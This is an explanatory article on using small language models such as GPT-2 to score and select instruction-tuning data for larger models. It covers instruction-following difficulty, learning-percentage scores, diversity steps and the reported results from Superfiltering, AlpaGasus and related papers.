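# Using weaker models to select instruction-tuning data for stronger models

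## What does it mean for a weak model to choose a strong model's training data?

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of a request and a desired response. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge but does not teach it to answer requests consistently, which it learns from the pairs. For example, one pair in the Alpaca dataset has the request "Translate the phrase 'Bonne chance' into English" and the response "Good luck." During training, the model assigns a probability to each token of the response in turn, given the request, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make those tokens more probable.

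Alpaca holds 52,002 such pairs. Stanford researchers generated them with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and their quality varies a lot. In one pair, the question is whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, and the response is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." In another, the request is for a company logo, and the response is only a placeholder. Training on the whole collection takes computing time and includes the bad pairs, so researchers look for a subset that trains the model equally well or better. In 2024, two groups reported that a small model could pick that subset for a much larger model.

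### From candidate pool to trained model

Selection starts from a candidate pool, the full set of available examples. A filter model, which many papers call a proxy model, scores each example, and the examples are ranked by score. The selection budget sets how many are kept, either as a share of the pool or as every example above a score threshold. The target model then trains on the kept examples in the usual way.

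Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to score the Alpaca dataset. They kept 5% of the examples, about 2,600, and trained LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on them. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, used a filter as small as 350 million parameters to select data for a 13-billion-parameter model, both from the OPT family. The natural baseline for a weak filter is self-filtering, in which the target model scores its own candidate data. But a weak filter that matches self-filtering can still be useless if self-filtering does no better than random selection, so the comparisons with self-filtering and with random selection need separate experiments.

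Ranking by score alone treats every example separately, so ten near-copies of one high-scoring example can all be selected. To guard against this, Mekala and colleagues first group Alpaca into 1,000 clusters of similar examples, about 52 in each, and then keep the same share of every cluster.

### The measurements

Most of the scores start from the model's loss per token on the response. For a response y of N tokens to a request x, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

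$$L(y|x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y|x) = e^{L(y|x)}$$

In an invented example, "Good luck" is two tokens, and a small model gives "Good" a probability of 0.1 and then "luck" a probability of 0.4. The losses are 2.30 and 0.92, their average is 1.61, and the perplexity is 5. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step. A larger model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 has an average loss of 0.46 and a perplexity of 1.58. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a response is correct, so a fluent falsehood can have a lower perplexity than an excellent but unusual answer.

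Larger models generally have lower perplexities, so the raw values of two models will differ. This hardly matters for selection, which ranks the examples and keeps as many as the budget allows, as long as the models put the examples in the same order. Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from -1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Suppose a small model's perplexities on five examples are 5, 8, 12, 20 and 40, and a large model's are 2.1, 1.6, 3, 6 and 5. Ranked from lowest to highest perplexity, the examples are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the small model and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for the large one. *Superfiltering* uses Spearman's coefficient, which is based on the squared differences in rank. These sum to 4, so the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Mekala and colleagues use Kendall's coefficient, which is based on whether the models order each pair of examples the same way. They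 agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two, so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the two coefficients can differ for the same rankings, figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

In the toy case, both models keep the same pair when the budget is two examples from the high-perplexity end. With a budget of one, they keep different examples, although the correlation is still 0.8. Agreement over the whole pool doesn't guarantee agreement at the top of the ranking, which is the only part a small budget uses.

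To test the selected data, researchers usually train one model on the subset and another on the full pool, give both the same test requests, and ask a judge which response is better. The winning score is the subset model's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons, plus 1. It runs from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning parity. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had three people compare two 13-billion-parameter models on 160 requests, one trained on a filtered part of Alpaca and the other on all of it. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33, so its winning score is (63 − 33)/160 + 1, or about 1.19. A record of 95 wins, 65 losses and no ties gives the same score, so the score doesn't show how often the two models tied.

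More often the judge is a language model such as GPT-4. These judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Chen and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count a win only if the model wins twice, or wins once and draws once. Mekala and colleagues instead report a plain win rate, where 50 means the two models are equal.

### How researchers came to small filters

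The idea is older than language models of this kind. In 1994, David Lewis and Jason Catlett used a naive Bayes classifier, a statistical model that needs very little computation, to choose which examples people should label for a decision tree that needed more. *Selection via Proxy* (Coleman, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to deep neural networks that classify images and product reviews.

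Their clearest result comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The target was ResNet164, a 164-layer network that takes four hours to train. The proxy was ResNet20, which trains in 26 minutes and has an error rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. While training the proxy, the researchers counted "forgetting events", the times it misclassified an image it had previously classified correctly, and they kept the half of the images with the most. ResNet164 trained on that half showed no significant rise in error, and the whole process, including training the proxy, was 1.6 times faster than training ResNet164 on all the images. They also found that rankings from networks of different depths correlated about as well as rankings from two training runs of the same network. Much of the disagreement between a small and a large network may therefore be ordinary run-to-run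 noise.

The method did not work on every dataset. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, Coleman and colleagues could not remove a significant share of the data without raising the target model's error, although the selected subsets did beat random ones. On Amazon Review Full, where the task is to predict a review's star rating, selection did not beat random sampling. In both cases the large target model did no better when it selected the data itself, so the problem seems to lie with the selection rule or the data rather than with the use of a weaker model.

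Classification is also an easier setting than instruction tuning. A classifier's uncertainty is a single probability distribution over a fixed list of classes, while a request for a short story has many acceptable responses. Coleman and colleagues chose classification partly for this reason.

Interest in small instruction datasets grew with *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 that they wrote, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers tended to prefer its responses to those of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. *LIMA* proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis as an explanation: a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and instruction tuning mostly teaches it a format for talking to users. If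 this is right, a few good examples should be enough for instruction tuning.

*LIMA*'s thousand examples were not drawn from Alpaca, so comparing the two mixes the effect of fewer examples with the effect of better sources and does not prove that filtering works. A smaller experiment in the same paper tests filtering more directly. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples in each case, quality and style filters raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues curated their data largely by hand and call writing examples laborious. They also found that perplexity on held-out data did not track the quality of the model's responses, so they picked the best stage of training by inspection.

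*AlpaGasus* automated the curation with a strong commercial model. Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5. "Good luck" got 5.0 and the banana answer got 2.0. A threshold of 4.5 kept 9,229 examples, under 18% of the pool. GPT-4 judged models trained on this subset to be better than models trained on the full pool on all four test sets, and better than models trained on 9,000 random examples. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training time fell from 80 minutes to 14, and the estimated cost fell from $27.31 to $4.78.

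Results on standard benchmarks were more mixed. The filtered 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the full-data model on three of four, but on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 38.78 against 40.86. The filter also removed 88% of the examples that mention a programming language, compared with 82% of all examples, and Chen and colleagues attribute the model's weaker coding to this. A filter that grades each example on its own can unintentionally change the mix of subjects.

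Self-filtering removed the need for a commercial model. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) briefly trained a LLaMA model on 1,000 varied examples, then used it to score the rest of the pool for difficulty. In their human comparison, the model trained on the best-scoring 5% of Alpaca beat the model trained on all of Alpaca on 49 of 100 requests, tied on 25 and lost on 26.

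The remaining problem was the time that scoring takes. The target model trains only on the selected examples, but the filter has to process every example in the pool, so selecting fewer examples makes filtering a larger share of the total time. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues report that scoring Alpaca took 120 minutes through ChatGPT, whose provider limits the rate of requests, and 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B as its own filter. Both took longer than the training that followed, which led researchers to try much smaller filters.

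### Three cheap signals

A weak model can contribute quite different kinds of information, and papers on selection with weak models may have little else in common.

One kind of selection signal is the small model's own statistics on existing answers. A person or a stronger model wrote the answers, and the filter model only computes how probable they are, so it doesn't need to be able to write good answers itself. These statistics include perplexity; instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares a response's perplexity with and without its instruction; and the learning percentage of Mekala and colleagues, which measures how much of an example's fall in perplexity happens early in training.

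Another is an estimate of how much an example would help on a particular task. The best-known method is *LESS* (2024), short for Low-rank gradiEnt Similarity Search. A gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes it, LESS compares the gradient on a few sample questions from the task with the parameter update that training on a candidate example would cause. It measures how closely the two point in the same direction, averaged over several stages of training. Close alignment suggests that training on the candidate would lower the loss on the task. The method needs sample questions that represent the task well, and it needs far more computation than perplexity does. *LESS* reports 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor to compute the gradients and under a minute to select the data.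 Computing the gradients on a smaller model is an obvious way to reduce that time.

Another selection criterion is the estimated reliability of answers that the weak model wrote. The candidate pool contains requests without trustworthy answers, and the weak model answers them, as in research on weak-to-strong generalization, where a stronger student learns from a weaker teacher's labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activations, the probability that each answer is correct. They call this estimate a trust score and keep the highest-scoring answers. They report that purity, the share of kept answers that are correct, was 0.98 on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge but only 0.69 on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems.

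These signals can favour opposite kinds of examples. Mekala and colleagues keep the examples that a model learns slowest, reasoning that hard examples teach more. Uzunoğlu and colleagues find that trust filtering favours easy examples early on, which makes sense because a weak teacher is most reliable on easy questions. Both report good results, and I see no contradiction, because hard examples are worth selecting when someone competent has already written the answers but risky when the weak model has to write them.

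### Small, inaccurate or cheap

"Weak" may mean that a model has few parameters, performs poorly, or needs little compute to run. The distinction is easy to miss because GPT-2 is weaker than LLaMA2-7B in all three senses.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues define weakness by size, but in their experiments a smaller model can perform better than a larger one. Their smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 52.6% on five question-answering benchmarks, while OLMo2-1B, a larger model from another family, averages 43.1%. Coleman and colleagues reduced the compute needed for some of their proxy models by stopping training early, without reducing the number of parameters. Their fastText proxy, a simple text classifier, trained in under ten minutes on a CPU, while the target model took 16 hours and 40 minutes on a GPU. The proxy made more errors than the target, but its confidence scores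 were still good enough for selecting useful reviews on the easier task of telling positive from negative.

A smaller model can take longer to filter data than a larger one. In the timings from *Superfiltering*, the slowest filter was a reward model (a model trained to grade responses) built on DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than LLaMA2-7B. It took 1,400 minutes, nearly nine times as long as LLaMA2-7B.

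A weak model is useful as a filter because it takes little compute to run, and its poor performance does harm only to the extent that it makes the ranking worse. A weak teacher's mistakes are more serious, because the target model trains on any wrong answers that the filter misses.

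## How can a small model score examples without any training?

To score an example, a pretrained model such as GPT-2 processes the response twice, once after the instruction and once with nothing before it. Each pass gives a perplexity, and instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the ratio of the two:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y|x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

The model generates no text and its parameters don't change. A low ratio means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict, and a ratio near 1 means the instruction hardly helps.

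Suppose a response has a perplexity of 12 on its own. If adding the instruction lowers this to 3, the IFD is 3/12 = 0.25. The model can already predict the response well from the instruction, so the example counts as easy. If the instruction lowers the perplexity only to 9, the IFD is 0.75. The instruction helps, but the response is still hard to predict, so the example counts as worth learning from. If the perplexity rises to 13, the IFD is 1.08. The instruction has made the response less likely, which suggests that the two don't match.

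In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues therefore discard the examples that score 1 or more, then keep the highest-scoring of the rest until they fill the budget. With room for one of the three examples above, they would keep the one that scores 0.75.

Li and colleagues had introduced IFD a year earlier, in *From Quantity to Quality*, with a slightly different formula that divides the average losses instead of the perplexities. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, so a cutoff at 1 removes the same examples with either. Below 1, the two versions can rank examples differently. For example, if one response's loss falls from 4 to 3 when the model gets the instruction and another's falls from 1 to 0.5, the perplexity ratios are 0.37 and 0.61, which makes the second response look harder. The loss ratios are 0.75 and 0.50, which makes the first look harder. The perplexity version depends on the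 absolute fall in loss per token and the loss version on the proportional fall, so scores from papers that use different versions are not interchangeable.

The 2023 method also had a training step, because the researchers thought a model needed some basic ability to follow instructions before it could judge their difficulty. They first trained it on 1,000 examples, then tried fewer. Selection was weakest with no preliminary training, but even then the model trained on the top 10% of Alpaca beat the one trained on all of it. Training on 100 examples helped only a little, and using more than 300 didn't help further. For the newer LLaMA2 models, they skipped this step and scored the data with the pretrained model, using the prompt format of Vicuna, an open chat model. *Superfiltering* also skips the training step, using GPT-2, so its filter needs no training, no grades from a stronger model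 and no sample questions from a target task.

### Why perplexity alone fails

Dividing by the perplexity of the response alone helps separate the difficulty of following the instruction from the strangeness of the response's wording. Ranking examples by the perplexity of the response given the instruction would be simpler, but it would mix the two. Suppose a plainly worded recipe has a perplexity of 12 alone and 9 after its instruction, and a list of Latin plant names has a perplexity of 60 alone and 15 after its instruction. The plant names rank as harder by perplexity after the instruction, but the recipe ranks as harder by IFD, at 0.75 against 0.25, because the instruction helped much more in predicting the plant names.

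Li and colleagues argue that the mixture mattered less when models had to learn both facts and behaviour from their fine-tuning data. If pretraining now supplies most of the facts, a model may learn little about following instructions from text that is merely unusual. In their 2023 experiments, models trained on the examples with the highest loss did significantly worse than the model trained on all of Alpaca. Filtering by GPT-2's perplexity scores did even worse.

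### GPT-2 as the filter

For *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues used GPT-2 to score two datasets: Alpaca, and Alpaca-GPT4, whose responses come from the stronger GPT-4. They trained both LLaMA2 models on the top 5%, 10% and 15% of each dataset, or up to about 7,800 examples. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of the same base model trained on the full dataset. The test had 218 requests from WizardLM, a collection of more complex instructions. The winning scores were:

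| Dataset | Target model | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA2-7B | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA2-13B | 1.174 | 1.069 | 1.142 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | LLaMA2-7B | 1.014 | 1.064 | 1.078 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | LLaMA2-13B | 1.041 | 1.046 | 1.078 |

All twelve scores are above 1, but many are close to it. A score of 1.133 on 218 requests means 29 more wins than losses, and 1.014 means only three more. Because the test requests are a sample, each score has a standard error of up to about 0.07, so none of the six Alpaca-GPT4 results is clearly different from parity on its own. The Alpaca results are stronger. That all twelve scores are above 1 is also some evidence of an advantage, but weaker evidence than twelve independent experiments would give, because they share test requests and full-data baselines.

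Human evaluation gave similar results. Three people compared responses to 100 of the requests, with LLaMA2-7B as the base model. On Alpaca, the model trained on 5% of the data won 50 comparisons against the model trained on all of it, tied 18 and lost 32. On Alpaca-GPT4, it won 49, tied 5 and lost 46. The filter improved the model when the pool contained many poor responses. When GPT-4 had written the responses, the main benefit was needing only 5% of the data to do about as well.

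AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, shows the same contrast. With 5% of Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 27.75% to 33.04% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 35.00% to 45.71%. With 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, the gains were below one percentage point. Li and colleagues caution that AlpacaEval may favour longer responses. The filter may favour them too, so response length could explain some of the gains.

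Training on the selected data sometimes lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. With 5% of Alpaca, the smaller model's score fell from 47.02 to 45.21, but with 10% it recovered to 47.16. On Alpaca-GPT4, the smaller model scored below the full-data model at all three budgets, while the 13-billion-parameter model improved at every budget on both datasets. GPT-2's weakness is probably not the cause, because the original LLaMA-7B fell further, from 41.73 to 36.51, when Li and colleagues used the target model as its own filter in 2023. The drop may also be specific to older models. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selected 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 with a small model's IFD scores, and the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.81 to 63.37.

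To find out how much depends on the score and how much on the filter, Li and colleagues varied each while training LLaMA2-7B on Alpaca. The baseline in every row is again the model trained on the full dataset:

| Selection method | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| Diversity only (clustering) | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
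| IFD, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| IFD, GPT-2-large (774 million) | 1.165 | 1.046 | 1.193 |
| IFD, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 1.064 | 1.165 | 1.128 |
| IFD, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 1.096 | 1.197 | 1.156 |
| IFD, LLaMA2-7B | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

The choice of score strongly affected the results. GPT-2 computed both the perplexity and the IFD scores, but at a 5% budget the perplexity subset produced a model with 161 more losses than wins, while the IFD subset produced one with 29 more wins than losses. A random subset of the same size produced a model with 14 more losses than wins, so selecting by perplexity was much worse than selecting at random.

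Among the small filters, size made no visible difference. The average over the three budgets is 1.14 for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.12 for GPT-2-XL, which has twelve times as many parameters. LLaMA2-7B averages higher, at 1.31, but it is both the largest filter and the target model, so the table doesn't show whether the gain comes from the filter's strength or from its match with the target. Li and colleagues favour the match.

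They also compared GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B as filters by training one model on each selection and comparing the two trained models. Self-filtering won at every budget. The GPT-2 selection scored 0.853 at 5%, 0.761 at 10% and 0.927 at 15%, or 32, 52 and 16 more losses than wins. The result at 15% could be chance, but the one at 10% is very unlikely to be. GPT-2's ranking only partly agrees with LLaMA2-7B's, and the disagreement evidently makes its selections worse, but GPT-2 scores the data about twenty times faster. Its selections also beat those based on ChatGPT's quality grades, though by very little at 5% (1.028), and those based on a reward model (1.280 at 5%).

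Filtering with a weaker model instead of the model being trained seems to reduce the quality of free-form responses more than multiple-choice accuracy. When GPT-2 selected 5% of Alpaca for LLaMA2-7B, the trained model averaged 55.67 on four standard benchmarks, against 55.78 when LLaMA2-7B selected its own data. On AlpacaEval, which tests free-form responses, the scores were 33.04% and 36.78%.

### What a high score picks out

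Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from each Alpaca instruction and counted the most common pairs at both ends of GPT-2's ranking:

| Highest 5% by IFD | Count | Lowest 5% by IFD | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| write story | 117 | rewrite sentence | 124 |
| generate story | 84 | edit sentence | 74 |
| create story | 52 | classify sentence | 30 |
| generate list | 47 | replace word | 24 |
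| write essay | 39 | change sentence | 23 |

Requests for stories alone make up about a tenth of the highest-scoring examples. Editing and classification tasks are common among the lowest-scoring ones. The pattern is the same with LLaMA2-7B as the filter, except that requests for lists are more common among the highest-scoring examples. Li and colleagues conclude that high IFD scores identify instructions that need creativity and deep understanding.

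A more mechanical explanation is that requests differ in how much of the response they give away. A request to correct a sentence already contains most of the response, so a model that sees the request can easily predict nearly every token. A request for a story about a dragon specifies almost nothing else about the story. Once the first sentence has introduced the dragon, the request adds little to what the model can predict from the story itself.

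The length of the response strengthens this effect, as the formula makes clear. Let Δ be the change in a token's log-probability when the model gets the instruction. For a response of N tokens,

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Delta_t\right)$$

The sum is the pointwise mutual information of the instruction and the response, a standard measure of how strongly two pieces of text are associated. IFD is based on this sum divided by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose an instruction makes a response about 400 times as likely, so that the sum is 6. The IFD is exp(−1.2), or 0.30, if the response has 5 tokens, and exp(−0.03), or 0.97, if it has 200. The rule would therefore rank the long response far above the short one, even though the instruction was equally informative about both.

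On Alpaca-GPT4, choosing the longest responses can match selection by IFD, even though counting tokens needs no model. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) selected 5% of the dataset in several ways, including by GPT-2's IFD scores and by response length. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each subset and averaged the results over eight benchmarks. On Llama, IFD scored 46.94, the longest responses 46.82 and a random 5% 42.99. On Qwen, the scores were 56.81, 56.88 and 49.70, but nearly all of IFD's lead over random selection came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The similar averages don't prove that IFD and response length select the same examples.

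Like perplexity, IFD doesn't measure correctness. If the instruction asks for the capital of Australia and the response is "Sydney", the instruction makes the response much more likely, so the example gets a low score. The filter drops this wrong answer only because it was predictable. A long essay on the right topic with false claims would score about as high as an accurate one. The cut-off at 1 catches some mismatched pairs by removing those in which the instruction makes the response less likely. But an unrelated instruction will often change the perplexity of a long response very little, and a score of 0.99 puts the pair at the very top of the ranking. The rule therefore selects from the range of scores where mismatched pairs are hardest to distinguish from open-ended tasks.

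Researchers have therefore interpreted high scores in opposite ways. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025), which also computes IFD with GPT-2, treats a high score as a sign that the instruction may be ambiguous or unhelpful. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) treats it as a sign of difficulty. When the researchers rewrote instructions to improve them, the mean IFD rose from 0.6423 to 0.6823, which they took as evidence that the rewriting had not simply made the tasks easier. Under the definition of IFD, the increase could also mean that the new instructions predict the responses less well, and the mean alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

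Wrong or unrelated responses probably don't dominate the selected data, because a model trained mostly on them would be unlikely to beat one trained on the full dataset. When Li and colleagues trained models on the examples with the lowest IFD scores, the results were worse than with any other method they tried, including random selection, so high scores are somewhat informative. Difficulty may not be the reason, because reversing the ranking also replaces stories and essays with sentence editing, and the test requests are mostly open-ended, like the stories and essays.

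Han and Huang tested more directly whether an example helps a model with other requests. They placed each example in the prompt as a demonstration before several related requests and measured how much it lowered their IFD. They call this reduction in-context influence. If difficult examples were the most instructive, the same examples should rank highest on both IFD and influence. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by influence shared 10.1% of their examples, about what two unrelated rankings would give. On WizardLM, the overlap was 14.4%. Over the full datasets, the rank correlations were 0.39 and 0.26. Both are positive, although the paper's abstract describes the relation as negative. They are too weak to make difficulty a good guide to influence, especially among the highest-ranked examples.

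A useful demonstration may not be a useful training example, so Han and Huang also trained models on 10% of each dataset. Their full method gives more weight to influence on less similar requests and skips near-duplicates. Across two target models and two datasets, its winning scores against the full dataset ranged from 1.169 to 1.308, and IFD's from 1.186 to 1.294. The two methods scored within 0.02 of each other in all four comparisons. They define a good example quite differently but produced almost equally good models, so it is hard to believe that either measures the one property that matters.

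These results suggest that IFD measures difficulty only loosely. A high score mainly means that the instruction does little to determine the response, often because the response is long. Selecting high-scoring examples suits a general chat model that people will ask for essays and explanations, but it would remove much of the relevant training data for a model meant to edit or classify text.

### Keeping 2% with a diversity step

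Ranking by IFD alone can fill the selection with similar stories. Li and colleagues address this with a two-stage variant. GPT-2 first reduces the pool to the 20% with the best IFD scores. A second small model, with about 80 million parameters, then converts those examples into vectors that represent their meaning, and an algorithm picks a tenth of them, or 2% of the original pool.

The algorithm scores a possible selection with a facility location function. For each example in the 20%, the function finds the most similar example in the selection, then adds up these similarities. The algorithm looks for the selection with the highest total. A second dragon story adds almost nothing to the total, while an example from an uncovered part of the pool adds a lot. The IFD stage comes first because Li and colleagues expect diversity to help more when the examples are already good. Selecting for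 diversity alone from the whole of Alpaca did no better than random selection.

LLaMA2-7B trained on 1,040 examples reached a winning score of 1.028 on Alpaca and 1.078 on Alpaca-GPT4. Its average over four benchmarks was about the same as with the full data (55.43 against 55.25 on Alpaca, and 58.70 against 58.71 on Alpaca-GPT4). Its MMLU score fell by 1.5 points on Alpaca and 2.7 points on Alpaca-GPT4. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the diversity step, because no model was trained on the top 2% by IFD alone.

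### Later changes to the score

Fu and colleagues changed how IFD treats individual tokens. They found that for about 22% of the response tokens in Alpaca-GPT4, the instruction changes GPT-2's log-probability by no more than 0.01. After "famous scientist" and "Albert", for example, "Einstein" is likely whatever the question was. Such tokens pull the score towards 1. If the instruction raised every token's log-probability by only 0.01, the response would score 0.99 and count as excellent, although no part of it depends much on the instruction.

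Their selective version ranks all response tokens in the dataset by the size of the change, positive or negative, and computes the ratio only on the top 50% or 75%. If four tokens change by 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the ordinary IFD is exp(−0.3), or 0.74. Keeping only the last two tokens gives exp(−0.6), or 0.55. An example can score close to 1 only if the instruction makes some of the remaining tokens clearly more likely and others clearly less likely.

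The score can also be unstable. In a request for the average of four integers, replacing "average" with "mean" lowered the score sharply, although the task was the same. To avoid examples that score well only because of their exact wording, the method makes 30 versions of each example by adding small random noise to its numerical representation, then scores every version. It takes the examples with the highest average scores, twice as many as needed, and keeps the half whose scores vary least.

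The gains over ordinary IFD were modest. Using the better of the two token shares for each model, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 46.94 to 47.71 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.81 to 57.60 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Fu and colleagues tested the changes separately on six of the benchmarks. Each change alone gave most of the improvement, and combining them added little.

Other researchers have kept the cut-off at 1 and dropped the ranking. To select examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, *Quality over Quantity* (2026) discards every example with a loss ratio of 1 or more and then selects for diversity. This boundary needs no tuning because it follows from the ratio's definition. OpenDCAI's *SuperfilteringFilter* (2025), a ready-made component for data pipelines that computes the ratio with GPT-2, has a default range of 0 to 1. Users who want only the hardest examples have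 to raise the minimum. Using the cut-off alone avoids the ranking's preference for stories and long responses, but it removes only the clearest mismatches.

IFD is also used to clean preference data, where each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. One method in *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) removes pairs whose chosen response scores above 1, then a fixed share of the rest, starting with the lowest scores. Another compares the IFD of the chosen and rejected responses, and either removes the pairs with the smallest difference or swaps their labels.

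Another correction uses the model's own answers. *ZPD Detector* (2026), which measures difficulty by loss rather than IFD, reports that the model answers some questions incorrectly despite having a low loss on them. It raises the difficulty scores of these questions when they are below the dataset's average. This requires questions with checkable answers, and the model has to generate a response to each one, so the method loses much of the compute savings of a GPT-2 filter.

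Some researchers have gone back to self-filtering. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) computes IFD with the same base model that is later trained on the data, on the grounds that difficulty should be measured for the model being trained. The head-to-head results in *Superfiltering* support that choice when the extra scoring time is acceptable.

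## What can be learned from how a small model trains or fails?

IFD comes from a model whose parameters stay fixed while it scores the data. Training the small model on the candidate pool gives a different kind of score, because a model learns some examples faster than others. Mekala and colleagues measure this with the learning percentage, the share of an example's total fall in perplexity that happens in a given epoch, or pass through the training data. If P₀ is the perplexity before training, Pᵢ the perplexity after epoch i and Pₙ the perplexity after the last epoch, then

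$$\mathrm{LP}(i)=\frac{P_{i-1}-P_i}{P_0-P_n}$$

One method ranks examples by the learning percentage of the first epoch, which is the share of the total drop in perplexity that happens in that epoch, and keeps those with the lowest values. Suppose two examples start at a perplexity of 20. One falls to 8 after an epoch and ends at 5, so its learning percentage is 12/15 = 0.8, and it counts as easy because the model learned most of it early. The other falls to 16 and ends at 10, which gives 4/10 = 0.4, so it counts as hard and the method keeps it. The method builds on earlier findings that neural networks tend to learn easy examples first and memorize hard ones later.

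Computing Pₙ means finishing a whole training run, three epochs in these experiments, just to rank the data. The paper therefore proposes an approximation that needs only one epoch:

$$\mathrm{LP}_{app}(1)=\frac{P_0-P_1}{P_0}$$

The justification is that models tend to memorize their data within three epochs, so all examples should end at about the same perplexity. Under the approximation, the two examples above score 0.6 and 0.2, so their order doesn't change. But a third example, whose perplexity falls from 20 to 14 and ends at 13, has a learning percentage of 6/7, or 0.86. That makes it the easiest of the three, although the model has barely learned it. The approximation gives it 0.3, so it ranks as harder than the first example. On real data the two versions agree only moderately, with Kendall coefficients of 0.53 to 0.64, but the models trained on their selections were about equally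 good. In twelve comparisons on Alpaca, the approximation gave the higher win rate in nine, and the gap never exceeded 3.3 points.

To preserve variety, the researchers rank examples only within the clusters described earlier. They form these clusters by turning each example into a vector and grouping nearby vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A sentence-editing task is therefore ranked mainly against other editing tasks, and the hardest of these are kept even if story-writing tasks are harder. Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples that people wrote, has 300 clusters. When the researchers keep 3% of Alpaca, they take one or two examples from each cluster.

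### Results with OPT and Llama-2

Mekala and colleagues first tested the score with self-filtering. They split each cluster into thirds by learning percentage, trained one model on each third, and compared each model with the same base model trained on the full dataset. GPT-3.5 judged the responses to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval. The models trained on the hardest third all had win rates above 50. For OPT-2.7B on Dolly, the hardest third scored 10 points higher than the middle third and 23 points higher than the easiest. For every model, the easiest third did worse than a random third of each cluster.

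Larger OPT models needed less data to outperform versions trained on all of Alpaca. OPT-13B did so with only 3% of the dataset, about 1,560 examples.

Smaller OPT models then selected the data for OPT-13B. The trained model improved as the filter grew to 2.7 billion parameters, where it matched self-filtering (OPT-13B selecting its own data). Larger filters brought no further gain. With the smallest filter, which has 350 million parameters, the average win rate was 1.4 points lower than with self-filtering. When Llama-2-7B selected 10% of Alpaca for Llama-2-13B, the win rate was 4 points higher than when Llama-2-13B selected its own data. Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because a single win rate on 805 requests has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Small and large models' rankings of the data correlate positively, which makes it plausible that a small model's selection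 does transfer to a larger one.

A small model also filtered data about as well as a commercial model. OPT-6.7B trained on the 10% that OPT-350M selected won 50.25% of comparisons, effectively a tie, with the same model trained on data that GPT-3.5 had graded, as in *AlpaGasus*. With OPT-2.7B as the filter, it won 52.30%.

GPT-3.5 was chosen as the judge because it was cheap, and this choice matters because the selection favours long responses. Responses in the hardest 1% of Alpaca average 547 characters, against 270 in the whole dataset, so length may explain some of the gain, as with IFD. Ten students who compared two Llama-2-7B models were less decisive. They preferred the one trained on a self-selected 5% of Alpaca 58 times and the full-data model 50 times, with 42 ties. This gives a winning score of about 1.05, which is not clearly different from parity.

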